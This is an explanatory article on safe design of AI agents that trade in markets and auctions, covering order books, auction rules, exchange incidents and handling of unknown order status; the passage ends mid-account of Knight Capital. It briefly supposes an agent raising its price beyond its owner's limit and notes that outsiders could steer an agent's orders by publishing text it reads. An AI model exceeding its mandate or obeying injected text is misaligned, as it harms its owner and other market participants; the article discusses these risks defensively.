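# Safe behaviour of autonomous AI agents that submit orders to markets and auctions

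## Orders, auctions and the agents that now send orders

An autonomous trading agent is software that uses a trained model to choose buy and sell orders and sends them to a market without a person approving each one. The model is often a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The market may be a stock exchange, which the agent reaches through a broker, or an auction for advertising space, electricity or art. An order is binding, so once it meets a matching order, the account's owner owes the money or the goods. A mistake by the agent therefore costs its owner money at once. It can also hurt people who never dealt with the agent, because other traders act on the prices its orders produce.

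How much harm an order can do depends on the procedure that receives it, so the procedures come first.

### Orders and the order book

A market order asks for a quantity at whatever price is available, for example "buy 250 shares now". A limit order adds the worst price the sender will accept, for example "buy 200 shares at $10.03 or less". The limit gives the sender control over the price, but the order may never trade, whereas a market order almost certainly will.

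Most stock exchanges match orders continuously through the trading day. Limit orders that cannot be matched immediately wait in the order book, the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders. Under a rule called price-time priority, the order with the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Here is a small order book for one company's shares, with a letter for each trader.

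| Side | Price | Waiting orders, earliest first |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | C: 400 |
| Sell | $10.02 | A: 100, then B: 200 |
| Buy | $10.00 | D: 150, then E: 100 |
| Buy | $9.97 | F: 300 |
| Buy | $9.40 | G: 1,000 |

Four more orders arrive, one after another.

1. H sends a limit order to buy 50 at $9.99. The cheapest seller wants $10.02, so nothing trades. H's order waits behind D and E and ahead of F.
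2. A market order to buy 250 comes in. A sells 100 at $10.02, then B sells 150 at the same price and has 50 left. Had B asked for $10.01, B would have sold first despite arriving later.
3. J sends a limit order to buy 200 at $10.03. J gets B's last 50 at $10.02, since the price of the waiting order applies. C wants $10.05, which is above J's limit, so the other 150 wait at $10.03.
4. A market order to sell 600 comes in. J buys 150 at $10.03, D and E buy 250 at $10.00, H buys 50 at $9.99 and F buys 150 at $9.97.

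The seller in step 4 received $5,999.50, an average just under $10.00. The highest price any buyer still offers has dropped from $10.03 to $9.97. A large market order moves the price, and moves it further when few orders are waiting.

An order's status can be received, partly filled, completely filled or cancelled. After step 3, J's order was partly filled, and the rest was still waiting. A program that treated the order as finished or failed would go on to buy the wrong amount.

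### Call auctions and sealed bids

A call auction collects orders for a period and then matches them together at a single price, instead of matching each order as it arrives. This clearing price is normally the one at which the most shares change hands. Many exchanges open and close the trading day this way. Suppose buyers have asked for 100 shares at up to $10.05, 200 at up to $10.00 and 300 at up to $9.95, while sellers have offered 150 at $9.96 or more, 250 at $10.00 or more and 200 at $10.04 or more. The clearing price is then $10.00, at which 300 shares change hands.

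| Possible price | Shares wanted | Shares on offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.95 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.96 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| $10.00 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| $10.04 | 100 | 600 | 100 |

The clearing price is $10.00 and 300 shares trade. The buyer who was ready to pay $10.05 pays $10.00 like everyone else. Arriving a millisecond before a rival usually matters much less in this auction than in a continuous book, though it can still determine whose orders are filled at the clearing price, because sellers offered 400 shares and buyers took only 300.

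In a sealed-bid auction, each participant submits one bid (the auction word for an order) without seeing the others. If the bids for a single item are $100, $90 and $70, the $100 bidder wins under both first-price and second-price rules. The winner pays its own bid, $100, under first-price rules and the highest losing bid, $90, under second-price rules. First-price rules give bidders a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them and to guess how low they can bid and still win, but second-price rules remove that reason under standard assumptions.

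### How a language-model agent trades

Programs have sent orders to exchanges for decades, and most of these programs follow rules that a person wrote. A fixed trading algorithm might sell 100 shares every minute until it has sold 1,000, and never below $9.95. It always sends the same order when given the same data, and an engineer can read the code to find out why.

Other trading programs are trained by reinforcement learning, without anyone writing their rule. The program sends orders in a simulated market and receives a numerical reward, typically profit minus costs, and training shifts it towards the orders that earned more. The result is usually a network that takes a fixed list of numbers (recent prices, current holdings, time left) and chooses one order from a fixed menu. An engineer can't find a readable rule in the network, but its inputs and outputs are narrow.

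A language-model agent can read any text that someone gives it and compose any order that the broker's software accepts. Its instructions may be a paragraph of plain English. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a study of agents that trade options, describes such an agent as working in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. Suppose that trader J in the order book above is a language-model agent, and that its owner has asked for 200 shares at no more than $10.03.

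1. The software around the model fetches prices, the account balance and recent news, and adds them to the model's context, which is the text the model takes as input.
2. The model writes out an assessment and settles on an action.
3. The model calls the order tool, a function that the broker makes available to outside software. The call is a short structured request: buy, 200 shares, limit $10.03. Ordinary software carries it to the broker.
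4. The broker's reply comes back as text reporting that 50 shares have filled at $10.02 and 150 are waiting. The reply joins the context and the loop starts again. The agent may now wait or cancel. It may also raise its price, which its owner has forbidden.

In step 4, only the model's reading of its instructions keeps J from paying $10.04, unless software outside the model also checks the limit.

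Most of the agents that trade through a broker connect using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools. Wang and Saxena explain that the protocol places each tool's description and each reply in the model's context. The model therefore receives the owner's instructions, news stories and the broker's figures as a single stream of text. Someone who can publish text that the agent reads can try to steer its orders without access to the model or the account, which isn't possible with an algorithm that takes in only prices.

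Many agents also keep a memory. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) divide the typical agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, and contrast it with older practice, where a model only forecasts a price or a return. An agent that stores its past trades and their results may respond differently next month to the same prices, so a test passed today is weaker evidence about its later behaviour. Language-model agents and reinforcement learning aren't sharply distinct, since Xia and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the methods for adapting such agents.

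The research on how well these agents trade has a gap that matters for safety. Of the 185 studies, 80 tested systems that issue tradable actions, using a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Only 47 of the 80 report explicit transaction costs, and 47 (not necessarily the same ones) report their assumptions about how orders would fill. A backtest replays past prices, which usually don't react to the agent's orders, so it can show that an agent would have lost money but not how the seller in step 4 pushes the price down for everyone else.

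### How far deployment has gone

Agents with real authority to trade are easiest to find at retail brokers, which serve private investors. Robinhood, a US broker with about 27 million funded customers, opened a beta of agentic trading in May 2026, for shares only. It later announced agentic options trading for all its US customers. (A share option is the right to buy or sell shares, usually 100, at a set price up to a set date.) Wang and Saxena, who report these steps, found that Robinhood's documents are inconsistent about which option orders an agent may send. They also cite a September 2026 review by StockBrokers.com in which 7 of 14 brokers ran their own agent interface.

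Private developers have moved faster still. Wang and Saxena searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and found 215 projects for options-trading agents, 198 of them dating from 2026. However, 129 of the projects appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest, and 161 had no stars, GitHub's mark of approval from other users. The count is therefore good evidence that such agents are easy to build, but poor evidence that many people trade with them. More importantly, 17 of the 26 systems that Wang and Saxena examined closely, including eight broker interfaces among the 26, can execute an order with no mandatory human step. The safeguards used in place of that step vary widely.

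Banks and investment firms look different. The main evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth such survey, which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed some kind of agent. The firms described what the agents do as follows.

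| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms reported several kinds. And 2% of 105 is about two firms.

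The headline 80% is weak evidence about trading, because an "agent" in the survey need not send orders, and the most common types were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting plans for the coming year. Most of the 46% whose agents carry out actions must therefore be using them for other things. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also concludes that most of these agents make recommendations while people decide and execute. The answers are self-reported and describe only the firms that took part, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions, so they can't be generalised to the whole sector.

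Reports about large trading firms and their traders are consistent with this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relayed a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. A week later, St. Clair (2026) reported in the trade publication Risk.net, in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

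Traders have a stake in that forecast. The survey mostly supports it for their own desks, at least over the next year. But the forecast is already wrong about markets in general, because a private investor can hand an account to an agent today and needs no relationship with anyone on the other side of the trade. It is slightly uncomfortable that private investors can go first, because the institutions holding back have risk departments, while a private investor may be the only person watching their agent.

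### Four requirements of safe behaviour

An agent that sends orders behaves safely if it meets four requirements.

A safe agent stays within its mandate, the written statement of what it may trade, how much, for whom and how much it may lose. People had trouble getting delegates to do what they meant long before AI, as Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a November 2026 speech that Legal 500 summarises. He asked for governance, transparency and accountability rather than new regulations.

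A safe order has a limited possible loss, meaning that before it is sent, someone can state the most the account could lose on it. A purchase of shares with cash can lose no more than the purchase price. A short sale, in which the trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, has no maximum loss because the share price can rise without limit.

A safe agent submits honest orders. It is willing to trade on the terms it shows. It doesn't place orders to mislead others about supply or demand, and it doesn't conspire with other bidders over the price. Bidding less than an item is worth to the bidder, as people do in first-price auctions, is still honest because the bidder will pay what it bid.

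Finally, a safe agent does not destabilise the market. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, has examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures (a shortage of ready buyers or sellers). The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that as firms and consumers delegate more, risks will shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the system.

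An agent can meet the first three requirements and fail the last. For example, suppose the order book is as it was before the four extra orders arrived, and an agent holds 1,000 of the shares, which its owner has paid for in full. Its mandate is to sell them all today at no less than $9.40 each. The agent sends one limit order to sell 1,000 at $9.40. D and E together buy 250 at $10.00, F buys 300 at $9.97 and G buys the last 450 at $9.40.

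The order kept to the mandate, and the agent intended every share to trade. Measured against the $10.00 on offer beforehand, the sale could have cost the owner at most $600, and it actually cost $279. But the price has fallen by 6% in an instant, and the only buyer left in the book is G, for 550 shares. Any other agent instructed to sell after a 5% fall would now be selling into little demand. A $10,000 sale has this effect only because the book is so thin, but a hundred agents selling on the same news could have the same effect on a much thicker book.

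A limit of $9.95 would have prevented the drop. The agent would have sold 550 shares, the last of them at $9.97, and left 450 waiting for new buyers. It would also have risked missing its owner's end-of-day deadline. The owner takes on that risk while strangers get most of the benefit, so an owner writing a mandate has little reason to ask for such a limit.

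## When a market procedure has no single outcome

In every example so far, the rules and the orders together determined who traded, how much and at what price. Some procedures can instead have an indeterminate outcome, meaning that the rules allow several results, or none, for the orders submitted. This differs from ordinary uncertainty about other traders, because even someone who saw every order in advance couldn't work out the result from the rules. It also differs from not knowing an order's status, where a definite result exists but the agent hasn't learned it. An agent may calculate its loss for the result it expects and then get a different result that the rules also allow.

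A market procedure can have no single outcome for four common reasons: a range of possible prices, ties, conditional orders that contradict each other, and auctions with too many combinations to search.

### Price ranges and ties

Suppose a call auction receives only two orders, one to buy 100 shares at up to $10.20 and one to sell 100 at $10.00 or more. All 100 shares can trade at any price from $10.00 to $10.20, so maximising the number of shares traded doesn't settle the price. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2018) describes such an auction as clearing at a price where supply equals demand, but every price in that range meets this condition. The price chosen determines how the buyer and seller divide $20, the difference between their limits across 100 shares.

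A venue can settle the matter with a k-double auction, which sets the price by the formula

p = k·b + (1−k)·s

where b is the buyer's limit, s is the seller's limit and k is a number from 0 to 1 that the venue fixes in advance. With k = 0.5 the price is $10.10, with k = 0 it is $10.00, and with k = 1 it is $10.20. In a continuous order book, where the waiting order sets the price, k is in effect 0 if the seller came first and 1 if the buyer did. Fixing k produces a single price, but it doesn't make the limits honest. With k = 0.5, the buyer could have stated a limit of $10.10 and paid $10.05, and only a strategy-proof auction removes that temptation.

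When orders tie, the clearing price doesn't determine how many shares each tied trader trades. In the earlier call auction that cleared at $10.00, buyers took 300 shares, the first 150 of which came from the seller who had asked for only $9.96. That left buyers for 150 of the 250 shares offered at exactly $10.00. Suppose M offered 100 of those 250 shares and N offered the other 150 a little later.

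| Tie-breaking rule | M sells | N sells |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest order first | 100 | 50 |
| Pro rata (in proportion to size) | 60 | 90 |
| Random order, M drawn first | 100 | 50 |
| Random order, N drawn first | 0 | 150 |

Time priority rewards speed, and pro rata allocation rewards traders who overstate the size of their orders. N, for example, could have sold about 112 shares by offering 300. A random draw produces a single result, but until someone makes the draw, M has to be ready to sell either 100 shares or none.

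### Conditional orders that contradict each other

Some venues accept conditional orders, such as an order to buy one company's shares if an order to sell another's goes through. Suppose order X fills exactly when order Y fills, and order Y fills exactly when order X does not.

| X | Y | X fills exactly when Y does | Y fills exactly when X does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills | Fills | Holds | Broken |
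| Fills | Doesn't fill | Broken | Holds |
| Doesn't fill | Fills | Broken | Holds |
| Doesn't fill | Doesn't fill | Holds | Broken |

Every row breaks a condition, so there is no outcome. If Y's condition were instead to fill exactly when X does, there would be two outcomes, one in which both orders fill and one in which neither does.

Two agents can submit contradictory orders by accident. One owner's agent might submit an order to buy whatever a rival's agent buys, while the rival's agent submits an order to buy only what the first agent does not. Each order is reasonable by itself, and neither agent can see the other's, so the venue has to prevent the contradiction.

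A venue can ensure that at least one outcome exists by accepting only conditions of the form "only if". If X may fill only if Y does, and Y may fill only if X does not, the venue can fill Y alone or leave both unfilled. Leaving everything unfilled satisfies any set of "only if" conditions, and a rule such as "fill as many shares as possible" can choose among the outcomes that satisfy them. The venue can also let each condition depend only on trades that have already happened, as with a stop order, which is an instruction to a broker to sell once the price has dropped to a set level. These conditions can't form a loop because past trades are already fixed.

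### Auctions for combinations of goods

In a combinatorial auction, participants can bid for packages of goods as well as single goods. A bidder might want two neighbouring plots of land together but neither alone. The operator must find the set of compatible bids with the highest total value, which Niu and Parsons call the winner determination problem.

The number of possible allocations grows very fast with the number of goods. If each of 20 goods can go to any of ten bidders or stay unsold, there are 11²⁰ allocations, nearly 700 billion billion. Good algorithms skip most of them, but no known algorithm is fast for every set of bids. An operator with a deadline may therefore accept an allocation that it knows is within, say, 0.5% of the best.

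Such a small gap can still matter a great deal to one participant. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. Power station P offers all 100 for €5,000. Station Q offers 50 for €2,400 and station R offers 50 for €2,610. The operator must accept each offer whole or reject it, and it pays what the stations ask. P alone costs €5,000, and Q and R together cost €5,010. The difference is 0.2%, so if the operator's software stops searching once it is within 0.5% of the lowest cost, it may return either answer. The extra €10 hardly matters to the town. But if generating the power costs P €4,200, P makes either €800 in profit or nothing, and the result could depend on which allocation the software found first.

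Electricity markets work to tight deadlines. In *Aktuelle Entwicklungen auf den Strommärkten*, a presentation for the Austrian grid operator APG, Jachmann (2024) reported a plan to lengthen the calculation time for Europe's daily electricity auction from 17 to 30 minutes when prices move from hourly to quarter-hourly.

### Proving that an auction has exactly one outcome

An auction is soundly specified if every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome. Testing can't establish this, since it covers only the bids someone thought to try. Checking every case by computer is practical only for tiny auctions. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) cites an exhaustive check of whether the highest bidder would always come to believe it had won. With four bidders and three possible bids each, the check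 took just over an hour.

They used a mathematical proof instead. Their subject was the combinatorial Vickrey auction, an extension of the second-price auction to several goods. Each bidder pays

(the best total that the others could reach without this bidder) − (the total that the others reach with this bidder present).

In one example, two goods, A and B, are for sale. Bidder 1 offers $2 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. Bidders 2 and 3 each offer $2 for A alone or for B alone. The highest total is $4, which the auction can reach by giving A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, or the reverse. To break the tie, the auction attaches a random number to each bidder's possible packages and picks the tied allocation with the higher sum of these numbers. Both winners pay nothing. Without bidder 2, the others could reach $2, and with bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still gets $2 of value, so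 bidder 2 pays $2 − $2 = $0, and likewise for bidder 3.

The seller gives away both goods although bidder 1 offered $2 for them. This can happen because sound specification guarantees one outcome for each set of bids (and each draw of the random numbers), but doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good.

Caminati and colleagues split the proof into three statements.

1. Every valid set of bids has an outcome. A search that starts from some allocation and looks for better ones always ends with at least one.
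2. Any outcome is well formed: no good goes to two bidders, no bidder gets goods that the seller doesn't have, and no payment is negative.
3. No set of bids has two outcomes, because the tie-breaking rule selects one allocation and the formula then fixes the payments.

They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks each step. They also had to connect the proof to software that could run. A textbook definition states which allocation wins but not how to find it, so they wrote a second definition as an algorithm and set out to prove that the two always agree. That second proof was still unfinished in 2013. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2015) presented the completed work in *Sound auction specification and implementation*, and *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) confirms that Isabelle verified the agreement and then generated working code from the algorithm.

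Other researchers have done similar work for call auctions with many buyers and many sellers. *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (Sarswat and Singh, 2020) deals mainly with orders for a single unit. *Double Auctions* (2024) extends the results to orders of any size, which real markets need. The extended work contains about 450 lemmas and theorems and 9,000 lines of code for the proof checker Coq. The resulting programs are meant to be usable by real exchanges.

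These proofs remove one source of trouble, and probably not the largest. The verified code still needs ordinary, unverified software to receive bids and display results. Caminati and colleagues also expected their method to have only a second-order effect on auctions, because the most prominent failures tend to have causes outside the matching rules, such as bidders threatening each other. The matching rules weren't at fault in the next two failures either.

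### The opening auctions that did not run in New York

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens trading in each of its listed securities with a call auction at 9:30 a.m. On 24 January 2023 it ran that auction for only 597 of 3,421 securities. The SEC, the US securities regulator, traces the cause in *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), an order that NYSE accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

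1. The evening before, staff switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. Afterwards they sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off, and so left the backup running. An automatic check failed, but staff marked it as resolved.
2. Overnight the backup connected to the market's shared data feed before the main system did for 2,824 securities. It sent out leftover quotes for them with a price of zero and a quantity of zero.
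3. The main system took any NYSE quote as a sign that the security had already had its auction. Staff noticed the backup and restarted the main system at 1:48 a.m., but the same false signs came back through the feed.
4. At 9:30 the main system skipped 2,824 auctions and went straight to continuous trading.

The system cancelled orders meant only for the auction and matched whatever was left in the book. In 84 securities, the first trades were so far from prevailing prices that they triggered automatic trading pauses. Prices fell by 10% or more in 81 securities, and one company's shares swung by over 27% within milliseconds. NYSE posted a notice at 9:48 that all systems were operational. Its staff discovered at about 10:09 that auctions were missing, and at 10:53 they still didn't know how many.

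NYSE then cancelled more than 4,000 trades. According to Bloomberg Law's *NYSE Says Certain Trades to Be Canceled After Glitch at Open* (2023), the exchange announced that it would cancel trades in securities that had no opening auction if the trades took place before the day's price limits were set and were too far from a reference price. Reuters' *NYSE glitch leads to busted trades, prompts investigation* (2023) reports that the exchange's list covered 251 securities, so most of the securities without an auction apparently kept all their trades. NYSE paid over $5.77 million to member firms that claimed losses, and the SEC imposed a $9 million penalty.

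A cancelled trade can do more damage than a bad one. Suppose an agent bought 1,000 shares on NYSE at $73 in the first moments of trading and sold them on another exchange at $100, for an apparent profit of $27,000. If NYSE cancels the purchase but the sale stands, the agent is left with an unintended short position. If it then buys the shares it owes at $104, it loses $4,000, and it could lose far more if the price rises further before it buys.

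### Two prices for the same electricity

Europe's power exchanges pool their customers' orders every day in an auction called Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC). One algorithm sets the next day's prices and the flow of power across each border. In a partial decoupling, an exchange that can't deliver its orders by 13:05 drops out of the auction and falls back on a separate procedure.

On 25 June 2024, EPEX SPOT, a large power exchange, dropped out of the common auction it shared with other exchanges. SDAC's *report on the partial decoupling incident of June 25, 2024* (2024) explains that a feature upgrade at 10:08 locked customers out of EPEX's trading system. The other exchanges extended the noon deadline to 12:20, but EPEX still couldn't collect its orders. It later ran local auctions for Germany-Luxembourg, France, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland, and published the results at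 15:06. Each of these areas then had two prices, one at EPEX and one at the exchanges that had stayed in the common auction.

Molteni (2024), in *Day-ahead power price spreads soar as markets decouple on technical issue*, recorded how far apart they were.

| Price per MWh | EPEX SPOT, local auction | Nord Pool, common auction |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €492.04 | €103.01 |
| France | €2.96 | €105.98 |

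EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) attributes the peaks partly to the lack of cross-border capacity. The common auction could use all the capacity available for coupling, and EPEX's local auctions had none. Cheap French power therefore couldn't reach German buyers through EPEX. The German price went as high as €2,325.83 in single hours, according to *Electricity market in the second quarter of 2024* (2024) by SMARD, Germany's official market data site.

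EPEX SPOT didn't cancel any trades and confirmed that it had calculated the prices correctly from the orders it received. The derivatives exchange EEX, which belongs to the same group, uses these prices to settle electricity futures (contracts on the price of power over a coming period). After a review, EEX (2024) kept the unusual prices in its benchmarks, so the event also affected traders who held futures but had sent no order to EPEX that day. NYSE had cancelled its strangest trades, so an agent can't count on an exchange either cancelling such trades or letting them stand.

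Suppose a company sells 10 MWh from its German power station through Nord Pool in every hour of the day, while its retail business buys 10 MWh an hour through EPEX. Normally both exchanges have the same price, so the two orders offset each other. At the prices in the table, the company would have lost €389.03 on each of 240 MWh, or €93,367 in total. If it had sold through EPEX and bought through Nord Pool, it would have gained the same amount.

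Participants had about an hour to react while EPEX's order book was open before its local auctions. An agent that had sent its orders in the morning and moved on to other work would have missed that chance. An agent that relied on the official messages could also have made a mistake, because the first warning left out some of the affected areas and the correction came about ten minutes later. People aren't obviously better prepared. Jachmann noted that 15 Austrian participants had registered for that spring's training session on decoupling, but only six had taken an active part.

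This was the sixth partial decoupling in over 3,700 sessions since 2014. SDAC's *report on the partial decoupling incident of July 24, 2024* (2024) describes the seventh, which came a month later when the Czech exchange dropped out. The separate auctions for trading closer to delivery have also had failures, and SIDC's *Report on Automatic Partial Decoupling with Regards to the Intraday Auction (IDA1)* (2025) covers one of them. Fallback procedures are rarely used, but an agent that trades for years should expect to encounter one.

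### A worst-case rule for submitting orders

A cautious agent could follow this rule: submit an order only if every outcome that the rules permit, fallback and cancellation included, stays within the loss limit. In symbols, let x be everything the agent would have outstanding, O(x) the set of permitted outcomes and L(o) the loss in outcome o. The agent submits only if

max L(o) over all o in O(x) ≤ loss limit.

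The calculation has to cover all orders and holdings together. In the NYSE example, the possible loss from each of the two trades would have looked limited by itself, but the combined possible loss was unlimited.

The set O(x) also has to include some outcomes that the market's rules forbid. NYSE's rules required the opening auctions, and the SEC found that the exchange broke those rules. An agent that had considered only outcomes the rules allow would have missed this one.

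In the first example of this section, the agent gives up almost nothing by following the rule. Suppose an agent wants to buy the 100 shares because a customer will buy them from it at $10.15 if it can get them, and the agent must not lose money on the deal. A limit of $10.20 fails the test, since the agent might pay $10.20 and lose $5. Knowing that the venue uses k = 0.5 doesn't help, because the seller's limit might also be $10.20. The agent therefore lowers its limit to $10.15.

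The owner of power station P should likewise wait for the auction result before buying fuel, if it can. The company with two electricity orders could supply its customers from its own power station and submit neither order.

Sometimes doing nothing is also dangerous. An electricity retailer that buys no power in the day-ahead auction must buy it later, at a still unknown price, because its customers will use electricity regardless. If every option breaks the loss limit, the retailer can choose the minimax option, which Niu and Parsons define as the one with the best worst case.

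The rule is too cautious for an agent moving $10,000 from one company's shares to another's at the open, in an account with no spare cash. The agent would send auction-only orders to sell 1,000 shares of the first company and buy 1,000 of the second, both at about $10. On a morning like 24 January 2023, the exchange might cancel the sale and fill the purchase. The account would then owe $10,000 and hold an extra $10,000 of shares, which could in principle become worthless. If the loss limit is $2,000, the rule forbids sending the orders together, so the agent must wait to buy until the exchange can no longer cancel the sale.

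Suppose the delay costs $5 on average, and that sending both orders together would miss the auction once in 1,000 mornings, at a cost of about $500. The expected loss from sending them together is then about 50 cents a morning, so an owner who follows the rule pays ten times as much to avoid that loss.

A probability-based limit would allow the switch. It might require that each set of orders have less than a 1% chance of losing more than $400, and here the chance is 0.1%. But such a limit is easy to set badly. In a daily auction, a 1% chance each day permits three or four such losses a year on average. Up to June 2024, partial decouplings occurred in about one session in 600. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is roughly 45%, though some would affect exchanges that the agent doesn't use. The limit also treats losses of $401 and $4 million alike.

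The probabilities may also be wrong. SMARD's price series for Germany showed the common auction's prices on the day of the decoupling and left out EPEX's. Its highest price for that quarter was €235.52, about a tenth of what some buyers at EPEX paid. An agent that learned its probabilities from this official record would conclude that such prices hadn't occurred.

It seems best to use both limits. The worst-case rule should apply to losses that are unlimited or that the owner couldn't survive, however improbable. A probability-based limit can apply to smaller losses. The agent that bought at $73 and sold at $100 would then have had to wait until its purchase was safe from cancellation before selling. The agent switching between two companies could send both orders at once if its owner could bear losing the extra $10,000.

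## Order errors and orders whose status is unknown

Even when the market has produced one definite result, an agent may not know it, or may have sent an order that its owner never meant. Both problems are older than language models. A US broker lost over $460 million to a runaway program in 2012, and an electricity trader lost about €50 million on a mistaken bid in 2023.

### What a missing reply leaves open

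Suppose an agent sends an order to buy 1,000 shares at $10, and its software stops waiting for a reply after ten seconds. The agent cannot tell from this timeout what happened to the order. The order may never have reached the broker, it may have filled and the reply been lost, or it may still be in a queue and reach the exchange a minute later.

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, publishes instructions for programs that send it orders. They separate replies that settle an order's status from replies that don't.

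| Reply from Binance | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|
| Error −1013, invalid message | The order never reached the software that matches orders |
| Error −1007, timeout | The order may or may not have gone through |
| Any code from 500 to 599, server error | The order may or may not have gone through |
| Code 409, after a request to cancel one order and place another | One half of the request worked, for example the new order is in place but the old one wasn't cancelled |

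Binance's *General REST API Information* tells clients not to treat a server error as a failure, because the order could have succeeded. According to Binance's *General Info*, such an error can occur when the part of the exchange that communicates with clients passes on a request but gets no response in time, so it cannot report what happened to the order.

An agent that treats a timeout as a failure will resend the order. Suppose it is buying 1,000 shares at $10 each and resends the order three times, each time with a new identifier. If all four orders arrive, it buys 4,000 shares and owes $40,000 instead of $10,000. It could also end up buying 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 or none. All four could plausibly arrive, because an overloaded exchange may be receiving every order but responding late.

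### Repeating an order without buying twice

The main remedy is for the agent's software to create and save a unique order identifier before it first sends the order, then use the same identifier every time it resends the order. If the exchange has already received an order with that identifier, it rejects the repeat, so the agent in the example buys either 1,000 shares or none.

This works only if the exchange keeps identifiers for long enough. If it compares a new order only with orders still waiting to fill, it will accept a repeat of one that has already filled, and the agent will buy twice. Orders that fill immediately are most at risk, so the agent's developer needs to find out how the exchange checks for repeats before relying on the identifier.

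The agent should therefore query the order's status before resubmitting the order, as Binance's *Response format* recommends after a server error. But a query sent too soon can return "Order does not exist" for an order the exchange has received. *FAQ*, a thread on Binance's developer forum, explains that the query reads from a database that new orders take a moment to reach. One developer in the thread called this behaviour a bug in the design.

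Repeatedly asking for an order's status isn't safe either. Binance limits how many requests a client may send and automatically bans clients that keep sending them after a warning. A banned agent may still have orders in the market that it can't check or cancel in the usual way.

A careful procedure after a timeout looks like this.

1. The software records the order as unknown and leaves the identifier unchanged.
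2. It queries the order by that identifier. A reply of "filled" or "waiting" settles the matter for now.
3. If the reply is "does not exist", the software waits and asks again, and also looks for the order in the account's list of trades.
4. If the order still doesn't appear and the owner still wants it, the software resends it under the old identifier.

Step 3 has no natural end unless the request carries an expiry time after which the exchange must reject it, because a delayed order could otherwise, in principle, arrive however long the agent waits.

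The agent's software should also reconcile its records regularly by comparing its list of holdings, trades and waiting orders with the broker's. Reconciliation catches errors that produce no timeout, such as a fill recorded twice. When the lists differ, the software should stop sending new orders until a person or program has explained the difference. The broker's list is the better starting point because it determines what the owner owes, although the broker may still be waiting to hear from the exchange.

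### Counting unknown orders towards a limit

While an order's status is unknown, the agent still has to decide whether it may send others. The safe count treats every unknown purchase as though it had filled:

shares held + waiting purchases + unknown purchases + new purchase ≤ limit.

Suppose the limit is 2,000 shares. The agent holds 500, has orders waiting to buy 500, and has sent an order to buy 1,000 that timed out. These add up to 2,000, so the agent must not order any more. An agent that counted only the shares it held would calculate that it could buy another 1,500, and could end up with 3,500.

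Sell orders whose status is unknown need more care. Suppose an agent with a limit of 2,000 shares holds 500, and its order to sell them all has timed out. Before selling more, it must assume that the sale went through. Otherwise it could sell 1,000 shares in total and end up 500 short, with no limit on its potential loss. Before buying, it must assume that the sale did not go through, so it can buy at most 1,500 shares. An order that the agent has asked to cancel also counts as pending until the exchange confirms the cancellation.

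If the order for 1,000 never arrived, this caution needlessly keeps the agent from using half its limit until it finds out. That seems worthwhile for most owners, because the delay is usually short and an accidental position can be several times the intended one.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, shows how a firm can keep repeating orders that have already been filled.

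Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, did this too. It counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

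In July 2012 Knight prepared its router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring them to.

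When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working count of the shares filled. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after five purchases, but the eighth server kept buying. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

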